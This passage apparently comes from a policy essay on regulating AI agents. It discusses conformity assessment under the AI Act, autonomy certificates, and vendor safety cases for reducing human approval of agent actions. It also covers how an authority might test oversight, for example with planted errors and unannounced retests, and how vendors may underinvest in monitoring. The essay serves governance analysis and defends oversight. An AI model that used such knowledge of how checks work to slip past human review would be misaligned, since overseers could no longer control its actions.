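A related rule in the AI Act, Article 43(4), applies to systems that keep learning after their sale. It lets a provider describe certain changes in its first assessment and make them later without a new assessment. This may not cover a switch from approvals to alerts, but legislators could extend the principle. US regulators have a similar procedure for medical AI that adapts over time. But providers can plan only for changes they foresee, and gradual drift in an agent's behaviour is hard to foresee.

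*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests another use for this kind of argument, in certificates that state how much autonomy an agent has. If a certificate described the user as an approver, a vendor that wanted to make the user an observer would have to apply again. This would prevent the vendor from making the change silently in a software update, without forbidding the change itself.

An authority would probably have approved the August switch on the basis of a safety case, because Anthropic had comparisons with human testers, data from real sessions and attack tests by an outside firm. It might reasonably have asked for tests outside programming and a comparison with more careful reviewers, and the five-month preview left time for some of that. A startup with six employees would find it much harder to produce this evidence, so smaller companies might keep the standard design even when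 they had a better one.

A persuasive document could also get a worse design approved. The vendor chooses most of the evidence and knows its product better than the authority does. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governing agents well requires deep technical expertise that governments struggle to provide. Safeguards can also weaken after approval, as the training for single-pilot Cessna flights did. An authority could reduce these risks by choosing the planted errors itself, repeating the tests without warning, and ending its approval when the vendor makes a major change to the model.

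Vendors may also avoid looking for problems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the vendor, while a vendor that monitors little can plausibly say it didn't know. To counter this, the authority could treat missing test results as a failure and be more lenient with a vendor that reports a problem early.

Even this flexible route could accidentally produce a new standard design. Once an authority accepts the recruitment vendor's safety case, the next vendor will be tempted to copy it, including its limit of 400 applications. The authority could publish its reasons for accepting some cases and rejecting others, so that later vendors can see which parts mattered and which only suited the first vendor's product.
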